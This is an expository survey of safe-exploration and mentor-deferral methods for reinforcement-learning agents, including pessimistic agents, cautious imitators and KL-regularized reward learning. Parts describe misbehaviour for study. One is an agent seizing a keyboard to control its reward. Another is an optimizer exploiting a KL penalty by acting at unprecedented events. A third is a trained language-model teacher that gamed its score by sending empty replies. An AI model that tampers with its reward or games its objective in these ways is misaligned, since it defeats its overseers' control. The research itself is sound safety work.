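Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, use the same uncertainty estimate for both purposes. Their agent trains its policy partly on imagined experience from the model and gathers real experience to improve the model. In both settings it considers a few actions proposed by the policy, imagines several steps ahead for each, and picks the action with the highest

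score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty

α is negative in imagination, so the policy learns little from places where the model may be wrong. It is positive in the real environment, so the agent seeks out places that look both rewarding and uncertain.

In the main tests, α was −2 in imagination and +1 in reality. If each of the cup robot's plans is treated as a single action, the impossible plan would score 0.35 in imagination, against 0.76 for swinging, and 1.25 in reality, against 0.82. The robot would therefore try the impossible plan, fail and correct the model, without training its policy on the imagined success. But the policy proposes the candidate plans, so the bonus can't lead the robot to try the impossible one if the policy has learned to avoid the bottom of the cup altogether.

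Wang and colleagues tested the method on twelve simulated control tasks by adding it to MBPO, a Dyna-type algorithm. Average performance rose by 16.9 per cent on eight of them and by 32.8 per cent on the other four. Adding the method to DreamerV3, a latent-model agent, raised performance by 9.6 per cent on eight tasks with camera images and more than halved the real experience needed.

When each half was tested alone on four tasks, exploration in the real environment gave most of the benefit, and caution in imagination helped less. On one task with rare rewards, one of the eight runs with caution alone failed to learn a useful policy. With both halves, the model's prediction error ended up lower than with the original algorithms, although on image tasks it was higher at first because the agent was seeing more varied situations.

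COPlanner therefore keeps the self-check informative, but it doesn't avoid the real failure and even gives the agent an extra reason to try the doubtful plan.

### Correcting the model without running the plan

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, ask people to judge what the model imagines. A person who can't program a robot to catch a ball can still see that a ball shouldn't pass through a solid cup. The method repeats four steps:

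1. It measures how much an ensemble of models disagrees about each of many possible starting states.
2. It picks mostly states with high disagreement, chooses actions at random and has the model imagine the results.
3. A person says which of two imagined transitions is more realistic.
4. Training makes the preferred transition more likely under the model.

For single steps, the model's predicted chance that the person prefers transition A to transition B is

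p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each transition. If the model gives the ball a 10 per cent chance of bouncing and a 90 per cent chance of passing through, it predicts that people will choose the bounce only 10 per cent of the time. When they choose it every time, training shifts probability towards the bounce.

When people compare two paths, they have to be asked which is more realistic. In a maze, a flawed model might let the agent reach the goal in three steps by going through a wall, instead of seven steps around it. A person who is asked which path does better at the task might choose the shorter one and reinforce the error.

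Nobody has to carry out the bad plan, because people compare only imagined results. In the experiments, however, a program with access to the true environment replaced the people. It labelled which transition in each pair was closer to the truth, so the results show what accurate labels can do. Real people would probably miss subtler errors, such as a string that is slightly too long, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious violations.

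The main repair test used models of mazes trained on 500 transitions each and then corrected with 1,600 labels. The table gives the percentage of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Random queries | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

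Choosing queries by disagreement helped most in the small mazes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on randomly chosen states made the model worse, while RENEW reduced the model's error by about a third.

Labels carry much less information than real transitions. Training models from scratch with random queries took about a million labels to match 1,000 recorded transitions. A comparison also can't introduce an outcome that the model didn't generate. If both candidates show the ball passing through the cup, the person can only choose the more plausible one.

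The main experiments measured prediction error and disagreement, but did not test whether a planner stops exploiting the repaired model. RENEW also relies on disagreement to find errors, so it can miss an error that all the networks share. But it does not penalize the planner. If all the networks still predicted after the repair that the ball could pass through the cup, the planner would choose that plan, and the first real attempt would expose the error.

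## A pessimistic agent with a mentor

MOReL keeps a planner away from unfamiliar actions, but it needs a separate detector to mark them as unknown. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose own beliefs make it similarly cautious. The agent plans for the worst case among the world models it still finds plausible, and at any step it may let a mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and that it probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The second proof relies on the agent never testing some models that are wrong about untried actions.

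The agent is an idealisation. It can weigh an infinite list of models, such as every model that a computer program can express, and each model's predictions may depend on the whole history so far. Nobody could run this calculation, but the theorems are still useful because they show what even a perfect reasoner can and cannot learn from its own data.

### The worst case over the likeliest models

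The agent starts with a probability for each world model and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it chooses a policy as follows:

1. It ranks the models by their current probability.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. These models form a shortlist.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any model on the shortlist predicts.
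4. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

Suppose the hospital robot has four models of its two corridors, with these invented numbers:

| Model | Probability | Value of always going east | Value of always going west |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
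| C | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

A robot that averaged over the models would go west, which has an expected value of 0.69 against 0.59 for east. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic robot shortlists A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.97. The worst case among these models is 0.5 for east and 0.3 for west, so it goes east. With β at 0.8, it would shortlist only A and B and go west.

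### When the agent defers

Left to itself, the pessimistic robot would stay in the east corridor for ever. The mentor supplies the missing experience. The agent also has beliefs about how the mentor acts, which it updates whenever the mentor makes a choice. At every step it draws one mentor model and one world model at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and works out the value X of acting like that mentor in that world. It defers if

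X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

Y is the worst-case value of the agent's chosen policy, and Z is a fresh positive random number, for instance drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

In the example, Y is 0.5. Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor always goes west. If it draws model A, then X is 0.8, and the robot defers when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If it draws model B, it defers 10% of the time, and if it draws C or D, it never defers. Overall, it defers on 11.5% of steps. When it defers, the mentor goes west and the robot observes the result, which it would never have seen by following its own policy. If the west corridor really is good, models C and D lose probability until the robot drops them from its shortlist and goes west by itself.

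When every policy has a worst case of zero, Y = 0 and the agent always defers. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, so this happens only finitely often.

This trigger compares values rather than measuring how well the models fit, so a badly wrong prediction leads to deferral only if it changes the reward the agent expects itself or the mentor to get.

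### Matching the mentor

The theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's world models, and the two about performance also assume that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's mentor models. The first of these two is that, in the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's. The second is that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor approaches zero.

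The first proof works by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy kept being better by some fixed amount. The agent's probabilities for the true environment and the true mentor policy never shrink to zero, so it would keep drawing that pair, deferring to the mentor, and seeing what the mentor's actions lead to. Its shortlisted models would come to predict those results correctly one step ahead, then two, and so on. The mentor's advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, until discounting made it smaller than the fixed amount.

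The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5. The mentor averages 0.75, while the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

Neither theorem gives a time by which its guarantee takes effect. Cohen and Hutter point out that bounds on total regret are impossible in environments this general, because some contain traps that an agent can never leave. The agent may also never stop deferring, even as its probability of deferring falls towards zero. If that probability were 1/t at step t, the agent would defer about 14 times in its first million steps, about seven times in the next 999 million, and would keep deferring indefinitely. Cohen announced the paper in a forum post of the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns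 Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). Rohin Shah, in a comment on the post, summarised the result as a finite number of queries to the mentor, which is more than the theorem proves.

### The untested catastrophe

The third theorem is about safety. Let E be any event that a program could recognise, within a certain limit on computation, from the agent's history and its latest action, such as the robot driving off the top of a staircase. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time, though the mentor might still cause E. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know that it is possible.

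The proof compares the true environment, μ, with a model, μ_E, that is identical to μ until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. I will call μ_E the catastrophe model for E.

1. The catastrophe model is on the agent's list. The list contains every model that stays within certain limits on computing time and memory, and adding a check for E to the true model does not exceed them.
2. Until E happens, both models give the same probability to everything the agent observes. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays at its initial value, c.
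3. The agent's probability for the truth is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100. The reciprocal of this probability behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who plays fair games turns one pound into a hundred at most one time in 100.
4. The models left off the shortlist have a total probability below 1 − β. If the catastrophe model's probability is higher than that, it must be on the shortlist.
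5. Any policy that would cause E at the next action then has a worst case of zero. The agent picks a policy with a positive worst case if there is one. Otherwise Y = 0 and it defers.

Together these steps give the bound

chance of failure ≤ (1 − β) / (c × initial probability of the truth)

The catastrophe model may be completely wrong about E, since E could be harmless. The error stays hidden as long as the agent avoids E. If the mentor causes E and the reward is positive, the error is exposed immediately, because the catastrophe model gave that reward a probability of zero. After that, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing E itself.

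### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the agent initially gives the truth a probability of 0.1, and c is 0.01, so the catastrophe model starts with a probability of 0.001. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, 1 − β must be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, so β is 0.99999. The agent could then leave the catastrophe model off its shortlist only after the model's probability had fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, and by step 3 the chance of that is at most 1%.

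Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then starting the agent with the resulting probabilities. If this raised the probability of the truth to 0.9, β could be 0.99991. But data collected before E happens cannot change c, and c is tiny for complicated events. If every extra bit in a model's description halves its initial probability, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a c of about one in a million. With that c and a probability of 0.1 for the truth, β would have to be 0.999999999.

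One value of β protects against many events at once. The proof can fail only if the probability of the truth falls too far, and a fall too small to matter for c = 0.01 is also too small to matter for any larger c. The same 1% therefore covers every event with a ratio of at least 0.01. At most 900 catastrophe models can exist for such events, because each starts with a probability of at least 0.001 and the truth already has 0.1.

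Most of these events are probably harmless. The robot's shortlist might include one model in which using the goods lift brings zero reward forever, and another in which entering the pharmacy does. The robot then avoids each action until the mentor has taken it. In a long enough history, every action is new in some respect, such as entering the pharmacy with exactly seven blood samples on board. The robot can act only because models that single out such peculiar events are too improbable for the shortlist.

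### The mirror image

A model can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a model matches the truth except that it predicts E will bring a reward of 1 for ever. Until E happens, the odds between this model and the truth stay fixed, as they do for the catastrophe model. The agent cannot learn from its data which of the two models is closer to the truth, so its protection has to come from how it chooses policies.

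Suppose that E would leave the robot with a reward of 0.01 per step forever, and that the robot considers the optimistic model three times as probable as the true one. The robot also has a safe option worth 0.6. If it averaged over the two models, it would value causing E at about 0.75 and would cause E. The pessimistic robot has the true model on its shortlist, so its worst case for E is at most 0.01 and it takes the safe option. The optimistic model cannot raise that worst case, however much reward it predicts from E. It can make the robot defer to the mentor more often if the robot thinks the mentor might cause E, but then the mentor decides.

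This protection requires only one sufficiently pessimistic model on the shortlist. When the truth is among the agent's models, the proof shows that such a model exists for every event that is simple enough.

### When the truth is not among the models

If the agent is misspecified, step 3 of the proof fails, because nothing limits how far the probability of a false model can fall. Suppose the agent watches tosses of a fair coin and has only two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The odds between them rise and fall with the tosses. Each model's probability eventually falls below any positive level, and so does the probability of a catastrophe model based on it.

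The choice of prior can avoid this problem. Suppose 1% of each listed model's initial probability goes to a copy in which E brings zero reward forever. Until E happens, the copies together hold exactly 1% of the total probability, whichever models are most probable at the time. With β at 0.995, the models left off the shortlist hold less than 0.5%, so until then the shortlist always includes at least one copy. Cohen and Hutter do not make this argument and remark only that their theorem would hold for any list that contains a catastrophe model for each of its members. But the argument follows from how the agent builds its shortlist, and it does not require the true model to be on the list.

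The copies cannot provide the right definition of E. Suppose we want the robot to avoid every action that would start a fire. To recognise such actions, a program may need about as much computation as the true environment. If the true environment is too complicated for the agent's list, the correct rule for recognising these actions may be too. All the shortlisted models may then treat a dangerous action as a familiar, safe one, and the worst case over them will not reveal the danger.

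The agent can also become too sure of a false model. The earlier learner with four candidate models of a fair coin eventually becomes certain that the chance of heads is 0.6. Starting from equal probabilities, it needs about 170 tosses on average to assign more than 99.999% of its probability to that model. Even with β at 0.99999, the shortlist then contains only that wrong model, so the agent is no more cautious than an ordinary planner.

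A self-check could find that last error within a few hundred tosses, but the agent's deferral rule doesn't use this evidence.

### What a self-check would report over time

Suppose the hospital adds a self-check that compares the shortlisted models' predictions with what happens. Early on it would often find errors, particularly when the mentor does something the robot has not seen before. If the truth is among the models, these errors shrink towards zero, because Cohen and Hutter prove that every shortlisted model's predictions converge to the truth for the agent's actual behaviour, including its deferrals. The catastrophe models also pass the check, since they are wrong only about an event that has not happened.

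The predictions converge only along the path the agent follows. The proof covers a different policy, such as the mentor's, only if the agent keeps acting that way with at least some fixed probability. As the agent defers to the mentor less and less, it stops meeting this condition and gets less data about what the mentor would do differently.

The slowdown can be severe. Suppose again that the probability of deferring at step t is 1/t, and that one model has an error of 0.5 nats that shows up only when the mentor acts. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 against that model takes about nine deferrals. If the error first appears at step 1,000, the agent will have made those deferrals by about step 10 million. If it first appears at step one million, the agent will have made them by about step 10 billion. The 1/t rate is only an illustration, since the theorem does not give a rate.

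When the agent defers, the errors left uncorrected along the mentor's path tend to reduce its reward only slightly. As long as a plausible model predicts that the mentor would earn clearly more, the agent keeps deferring until it has enough data to tell whether that is true. If the mentor takes the west corridor and it is faster, the robot eventually finds out. But the robot gets no data about actions that neither of them takes. These may include an action that causes a catastrophe, or taking a third corridor that is better than the other two.

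After a long run without errors, the hospital therefore has good evidence only about the robot's usual trips. If the robot rarely defers to the mentor, this means only that it no longer expects the mentor to earn much more reward than the robot itself would in its worst case.

### Plans that leave out the mentor

When the agent calculates the value of a policy, it assumes that it will follow that policy forever and that the mentor will never step in. It therefore has no incentive to plan to avoid or provoke deferring to the mentor. But it can also get into trouble and defer too late.

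Suppose a slippery ramp leads from a ward to a staircase. Once the robot is on the ramp it cannot turn back, and after ten steps any action sends it down the stairs, which is event E. Each step on the ramp gives a reward of 1, while the safe corridor gives 0.5 per step forever. In the catastrophe model for E, the ramp has a value of 1 − γ¹⁰, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, this value is 0.10, so the robot stays off the ramp. If γ is 0.9, the value is 0.65, and the robot takes the ramp unless another shortlisted model gives it a lower value. At the top of the stairs every policy has a worst case of zero, so the robot defers, and the mentor has to pick the action that sends it down. This does not violate the theorem, because the robot did not choose the last action.

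In the forum post, michaelcohen answers cases like this by treating an action that will eventually cause E, with at least some given probability, as an event itself. Here, that event happens when the robot enters the ramp. The theorem covers it too if it is simple enough, though he acknowledges that it may be harder to compute than E. In a hospital, recognising a robot on the stairs takes much less computation than recognising every action that leads there.

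The coin-tossing mentor provides a stranger example. Suppose an observer watches the choices of heads and tails until they are 99% sure that the choices favour heads. Cohen and Hutter show that the observer is bound to reach 99%, however close β is to 1. Yet if reaching 99% is a simple enough event for the safety theorem to apply, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that takes the observer there. Both results can hold only if the observer usually reaches 99% on one of the mentor's fair tosses, after the agent's choices have brought them close.

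### Cohen's defence

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen replied that the theorems require the mentor only to act safely, which is easier, since people avoid many dangers they could not define. He also cited a corollary of the safety theorem. With the same high probability, an event that has never happened has no instrumental use for the agent, because any plan has a worst-case value of zero at the moment it causes the event.

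This is a good answer to the objection, but it depends heavily on the mentor. The mentor has to act safely in whatever situations the agent hands over, including at the top of the stairs. The mentor's actions also set precedents. If a porter once takes the robot into the pharmacy to avoid a crowd, entering the pharmacy is no longer unprecedented, and only the catastrophe models for narrower events still discourage it.

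Cohen also argues that leaving some models untested is desirable. His post considers an agent with two hypotheses about its reward. The first is that the reward depends on how satisfied its human operators are, and the second is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that takes the second hypothesis seriously has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses on its shortlist does not, because the first predicts that seizing it would make the operators unhappy. Cohen expects this to work at much lower values of β than the general guarantee needs. The paper gives a similar argument, but Cohen and Hutter label it informal and warn against relying on it.

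Cohen returns to the idea in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In one design he finds promising, by Everitt, the agent learns its goal only from the rewards that a known safe policy would have received. Such a policy presumably never tampers with the reward, so the odds between two hypotheses like these never change, and the agent keeps trying to satisfy both. Cohen considers this an advantage, but notes that it makes the agent less able to refine its understanding of its goal.

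Fixed odds can protect people when the agent has a suitable pessimistic model and plans for the worst case. But they also make it impossible to tell from the agent's own data whether it has such a model.

In the post, Cohen concedes that he does not know how useful the agent would be at a β we could trust. It would need more observations before it started to act, and it might never do much better than a human. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful in the paper's appendix, where they argue that people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them. But our example needed a β of 99.999%, and a pattern that involves untried actions does not become more certain with time.

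Cohen's later essay gives another reason for doubt. It considers a chatbot that may make a statement only if all its plausible models of truthfulness classify the statement as true. Cohen concludes that the chatbot could state only the most obvious and familiar facts. The pessimistic agent applies much the same rule to actions.

Nobody can run the full calculation, so any working version would be an approximation. Cohen suggests replacing the search for the worst case with an adversary, a program that looks for a simple model that fits the past data but predicts low reward for the agent's plan. Engineers could then influence the adversary through the data. Suppose they want the robot never to file a false delivery report, so they add many recorded cases in which false reports earned the lowest possible reward. A model in which every false report earns that reward fits the records as well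 as one in which only the reports people catch do. The adversary can pick the first model, and the robot then avoids even false reports that nobody would notice. This stops working if the records include a false report that went unnoticed and earned a good reward.

An adversary may also fail to find the harsher model. The robot's predictions about its ordinary trips would be just as accurate, so the self-check would not reveal the failure, and the first sign could be a false report. Engineers can test for this without running any plan, by checking the worst-case value the agent assigns to actions they know are dangerous. If that value is 0.6 for driving off the top of the stairs, the shortlist lacks the model that should prevent it. Unlike the theorem, this test doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

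## Agents that imitate a mentor or ask when a situation is unfamiliar

The pessimistic agent plans with models of the world and defers to its mentor when the mentor might do better. Other agents depend mainly on a model that predicts what the mentor would do in each situation. This model can have hidden errors too, because the agent can test it only against choices the mentor actually makes.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

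Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that has no world model and seeks no reward. It tries to choose each action as often as the mentor would, so that events unfold much as they would have if the mentor had acted throughout. It starts with a list of candidate mentor models and a probability for each. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the mentor chose.
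2. It shortlists every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks the mentor to act.

Suppose the hospital robot imitates a porter at a junction with two corridors and a steep ramp. It has two models of the porter, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. With α at 0.05, both are on the shortlist.

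| Action | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go west | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Go east | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| Take the ramp | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ask the porter | – | – | – | 0.3 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use the averages and take the ramp on 2% of its visits. The cautious imitator never takes the ramp on its own, because model A rules it out. Instead, it asks the porter on 30% of its visits.

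If model A is correct, each answer provides about 0.26 nats of evidence for it on average. After roughly six answers, or 20 visits to the junction, model B drops off the shortlist and the robot stops asking there. The visits when the robot chose for itself don't count as evidence because they provide no information about the porter.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients. A human agent picks restaurants for them based on four yes-or-no features, and the imitator has about half a million models of how she chooses. The clients made about 12,300 requests over 32,768 steps. The imitator asked for help with an average of 487 of them, or about 4%, and no client became dissatisfied enough to leave in any of the 20 runs.

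The imitator in this test was very cautious, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps of one run, the model with nearly all the probability assigned one choice a 22% chance. The imitator assigned it only 11%, because of a model whose own probability was about one in four million.

### The bound on unlikely events

The theorems assume that the mentor's real policy is on the list. The chance that it ever drops off the shortlist is then at most α divided by its initial probability. While it stays on the shortlist, the minimum for any action is no higher than the mentor's real probability of taking that action, and asking adds at most the query probability times the mentor's probability. If the chance of asking is 0.3, each action is therefore at most 1.3 times as likely as it would be with the mentor in charge. For instance, if model A is correct, the robot goes east 13% of the time instead of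 10%.

Over many steps these factors multiply. Suppose an event has probability p when the mentor acts for t steps. If we leave out a small correction, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays on the shortlist is at most

S / [ln(S / 27p)]³, where S = t² × (number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Here w is the initial probability of the mentor's real policy, and p is the event's probability under the mentor. The bound shrinks to zero as p does, so an event that the mentor would never cause stays impossible. For other events the bound is extremely loose. With three actions, 100 steps, α at 0.01 and w at 0.5, it guarantees a chance below 1% only for events where p is below about 1 in 10^24,500.

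Another theorem shows that the expected sum of the imitator's cubed query probabilities is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. But like the pessimistic agent, it may never stop asking.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The imitator asks when its models disagree, while the agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) asks when its situation is far from those it has already asked about. This agent is meant to learn in environments where some mistakes are permanent. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, an agent on its own can't find out which is which without risking the bad one, but a mentor can show it.

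Each situation is a point in a space with n dimensions, such as the robot's position, its speed and the width of the corridor. The central assumption, local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

| safety in s of the mentor's action for s − safety in s of the mentor's action for s′ | ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Safety is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and L limits how fast that chance can change with distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

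The agent also has a default learner, which predicts the mentor's choices from earlier answers. At every step:

1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its record for the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, or none exists, the agent asks. It then takes the mentor's action and adds the case to its record.
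4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

At random steps, the agent also asks what the mentor would do and uses the answer to train the default learner. If the situation is familiar, it still takes the action it had proposed.

The threshold ε limits the harm from a wrong proposal. The agent follows a proposal only if the mentor chose that action in a situation at most ε away, so following a wrong one adds at most L × ε to the risk. If L is 0.1, ε is 0.05 and ten wrong proposals are expected over the agent's lifetime, the total added risk is at most 0.05.

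*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) introduced an earlier form of this method, which covered only safety. The later paper proves that the agent also earns nearly as much as the mentor, although it never observes a reward. For a suitable ε, both the number of questions and the total loss of reward over T steps grow at most about as fast as

T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2)

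The number of times the agent asks grows more slowly than T, so it asks on a shrinking share of its steps. But with many dimensions, that share shrinks very slowly. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks on about 3% of its first million steps with one dimension, 10% with two and 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, halving that share takes about four million times as many steps.

The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare the second assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

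### Alarms for unfamiliarity and alarms for bad fit

An alarm for unfamiliarity compares the present situation and the proposed action with a record of past ones. The agent has all of these before it acts, so the alarm can go off before any error. An alarm for bad fit can go off only after the action, because it compares a prediction with the result.

Suppose the porter has only driven the robot west over a dry floor, and today the floor is flooded. An alarm for unfamiliarity can stop the robot at the junction, whereas an alarm for bad fit goes off only after the robot has skidded further than its model predicted. The later alarm may still be in time if the first skid is small, but not if that skid sends the robot down a staircase.

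The detector has to consider the proposed action as well as the situation. The robot that always goes east passes the west corridor many times a day, so a detector that checked only the robot's surroundings would flag nothing. Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask the first time it proposed going west, because it has no record of the mentor doing so there.

An alarm for unfamiliarity measures how much experience the robot has with similar situations, which doesn't show whether its model is right. It calls the porter to situations that are new but harmless, and it misses errors in familiar ones. If someone changes the lock on a door along the robot's daily route, the corridor looks the same and the alarm doesn't go off. An alarm triggered by wrong predictions would go off as soon as the door failed to open.

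### When the distance measure is wrong

A distance measure can leave out a feature that matters. If the robot measures only its position, a flooded floor is at distance zero from the same floor when dry, so the robot drives on. Local generalization fails for this measure because the risk differs greatly between situations at distance zero, so the proof no longer applies. A measure can also include an irrelevant feature, such as the date, which makes every trip unfamiliar. The hospital would notice this mistake within a day, because the robot would keep calling the porter, but it might not notice a missing feature until an accident.

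In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found a missing feature of this kind in CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, but in the test it could be anywhere. The trained agent kept running to the right and often jumped over the coin. The researchers let it ask an expert program for help and used 1,000 levels to compare several rules for when to ask.

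Rules that measured how unsure the agent was about its next action mostly triggered at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. A novelty detector trained on the agent's internal features did about as well as asking at random moments, and its requests seemed unrelated to the coin.

To find out why, they trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game's images and called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and called the expert on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to call the expert near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, presumably because the agent could succeed in training just by running right.

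No threshold on a distance computed from such features can detect a misplaced coin. This result comes from one game and one training method, and every rule for asking still did better than no help. But an agent that uses its own learned features to measure familiarity can miss a change for the same reason it acts wrongly afterward. A planner can also defeat novelty scores by searching for plans that look familiar.

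### Reward-seeking agents held close to an imitation

Developers of language models often train a model to imitate human text and then train it further to earn a reward. To stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward, they penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its behaviour and that of the imitation model. Making an action certain when the imitation model would take it with probability p adds ln(1/p) nats to the divergence, and taking an action to which the imitation model gives zero probability makes the divergence infinite.

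Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping an agent close to an imitation model fails when that model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted mentor. Suppose the hospital robot's faulty reward favours the ramp, and engineers penalise the robot for departing from the average of models A and B. The average gives the ramp a 2% chance, so the penalty for taking it is only 3.9 nats. If model A is correct, the porter would never take the ramp, and the penalty measured against the porter's actual behaviour would be infinite.

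The Bayesian predictor treats every action in the history as the mentor's, including the robot's own. After one trip down the ramp it discards model A, and the penalty for the next trip falls further, to 2.3 nats. The cautious imitator avoids this because it learns only from actions the mentor chose.

The general argument concerns events that have never happened before, such as the hospital's first power cut:

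1. For every model of the mentor, the predictor's list includes a copy that behaves identically until the power cut and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible.
2. The copy needs a slightly longer program. If it takes 20 extra bits, its initial probability is about a millionth of the original's.
3. Until the power cut, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes that ratio.
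4. After the power cut, the agent can behave like the copy for a total cost of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it goes on.

The extra bits must describe the reward, the event and the agent's target reward, and these descriptions can be short even if the resulting behaviour is nothing like the mentor's. The pessimistic agent's catastrophe models were also copies that no data could test before the event, but they made that agent avoid the event. Here the copies make the mentor's range of possible behaviour look broader than it is, and the agent exploits this.

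More training data doesn't solve the problem. It rules out copies that switch at events the mentor has already experienced, but there are always new events to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, taking a base-2 logarithm twice gives 4.3 for a million steps and 5.3 for a trillion, and the complexity must eventually grow even more slowly. The safe budget therefore hardly increases with more data.

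An imitator without a reward would follow one of these copies about once in a million power cuts. An optimizer looks for such chances because they let it get more reward. The paper describes an agent that waits for an unprecedented event, but an agent that could easily cause one, perhaps by switching off the ward's lights, would have a reason to do so.

### The silent teacher

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can run. To see whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model in 2024 to play a teacher talking to a student. The imitation model was Mixtral-8x7B, which also wrote the student's lines. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward rose with the score. The teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

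With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to send them too, and an empty reply scored 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on its first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing to send them used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the 20-nat teacher to the untrained model only 11.3% of the time, and the 10-nat teacher 15.3% of the time.

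A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitation model does only once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in this way in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent playing the teacher stayed within 10 nats of the model but not of the people the model imitates. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small average divergence per token is little reassurance.

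The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence is simple to describe, and the imitation model did not readily rule it out, as the theory predicts. But the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximising reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximising behaviour generally has a short description. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event of the kind in the theorem.

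*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes another way a KL penalty can fail. If the reward occasionally contains enormous errors, a policy can raise its average score by very rarely choosing outputs that have them. This barely increases the penalty and brings no real improvement. The problem can't occur when the reward is bounded, so it doesn't explain the silent teacher, whose score for each reply was at most 1.

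### A stricter reference, and later work

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the reference. While the true policy is on the shortlist, the imitator gives each action at most the probability the mentor does, so the agent's distance from the imitator is at least as large as its distance from the mentor. In the robot's case, the imitator gives the ramp a probability of zero, so no finite limit on that distance allows the robot to choose it. Sometimes no action will be within the limit, and the agent then has to ask for help. Nobody has tested this with a language model, because the exact imitator would take far too much computation and there is no established way to approximate it.

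A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that such a plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise a won chess game without being able to find the winning moves. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit an agent's abilities, and claim only that their agent could be safe and somewhat better than human.

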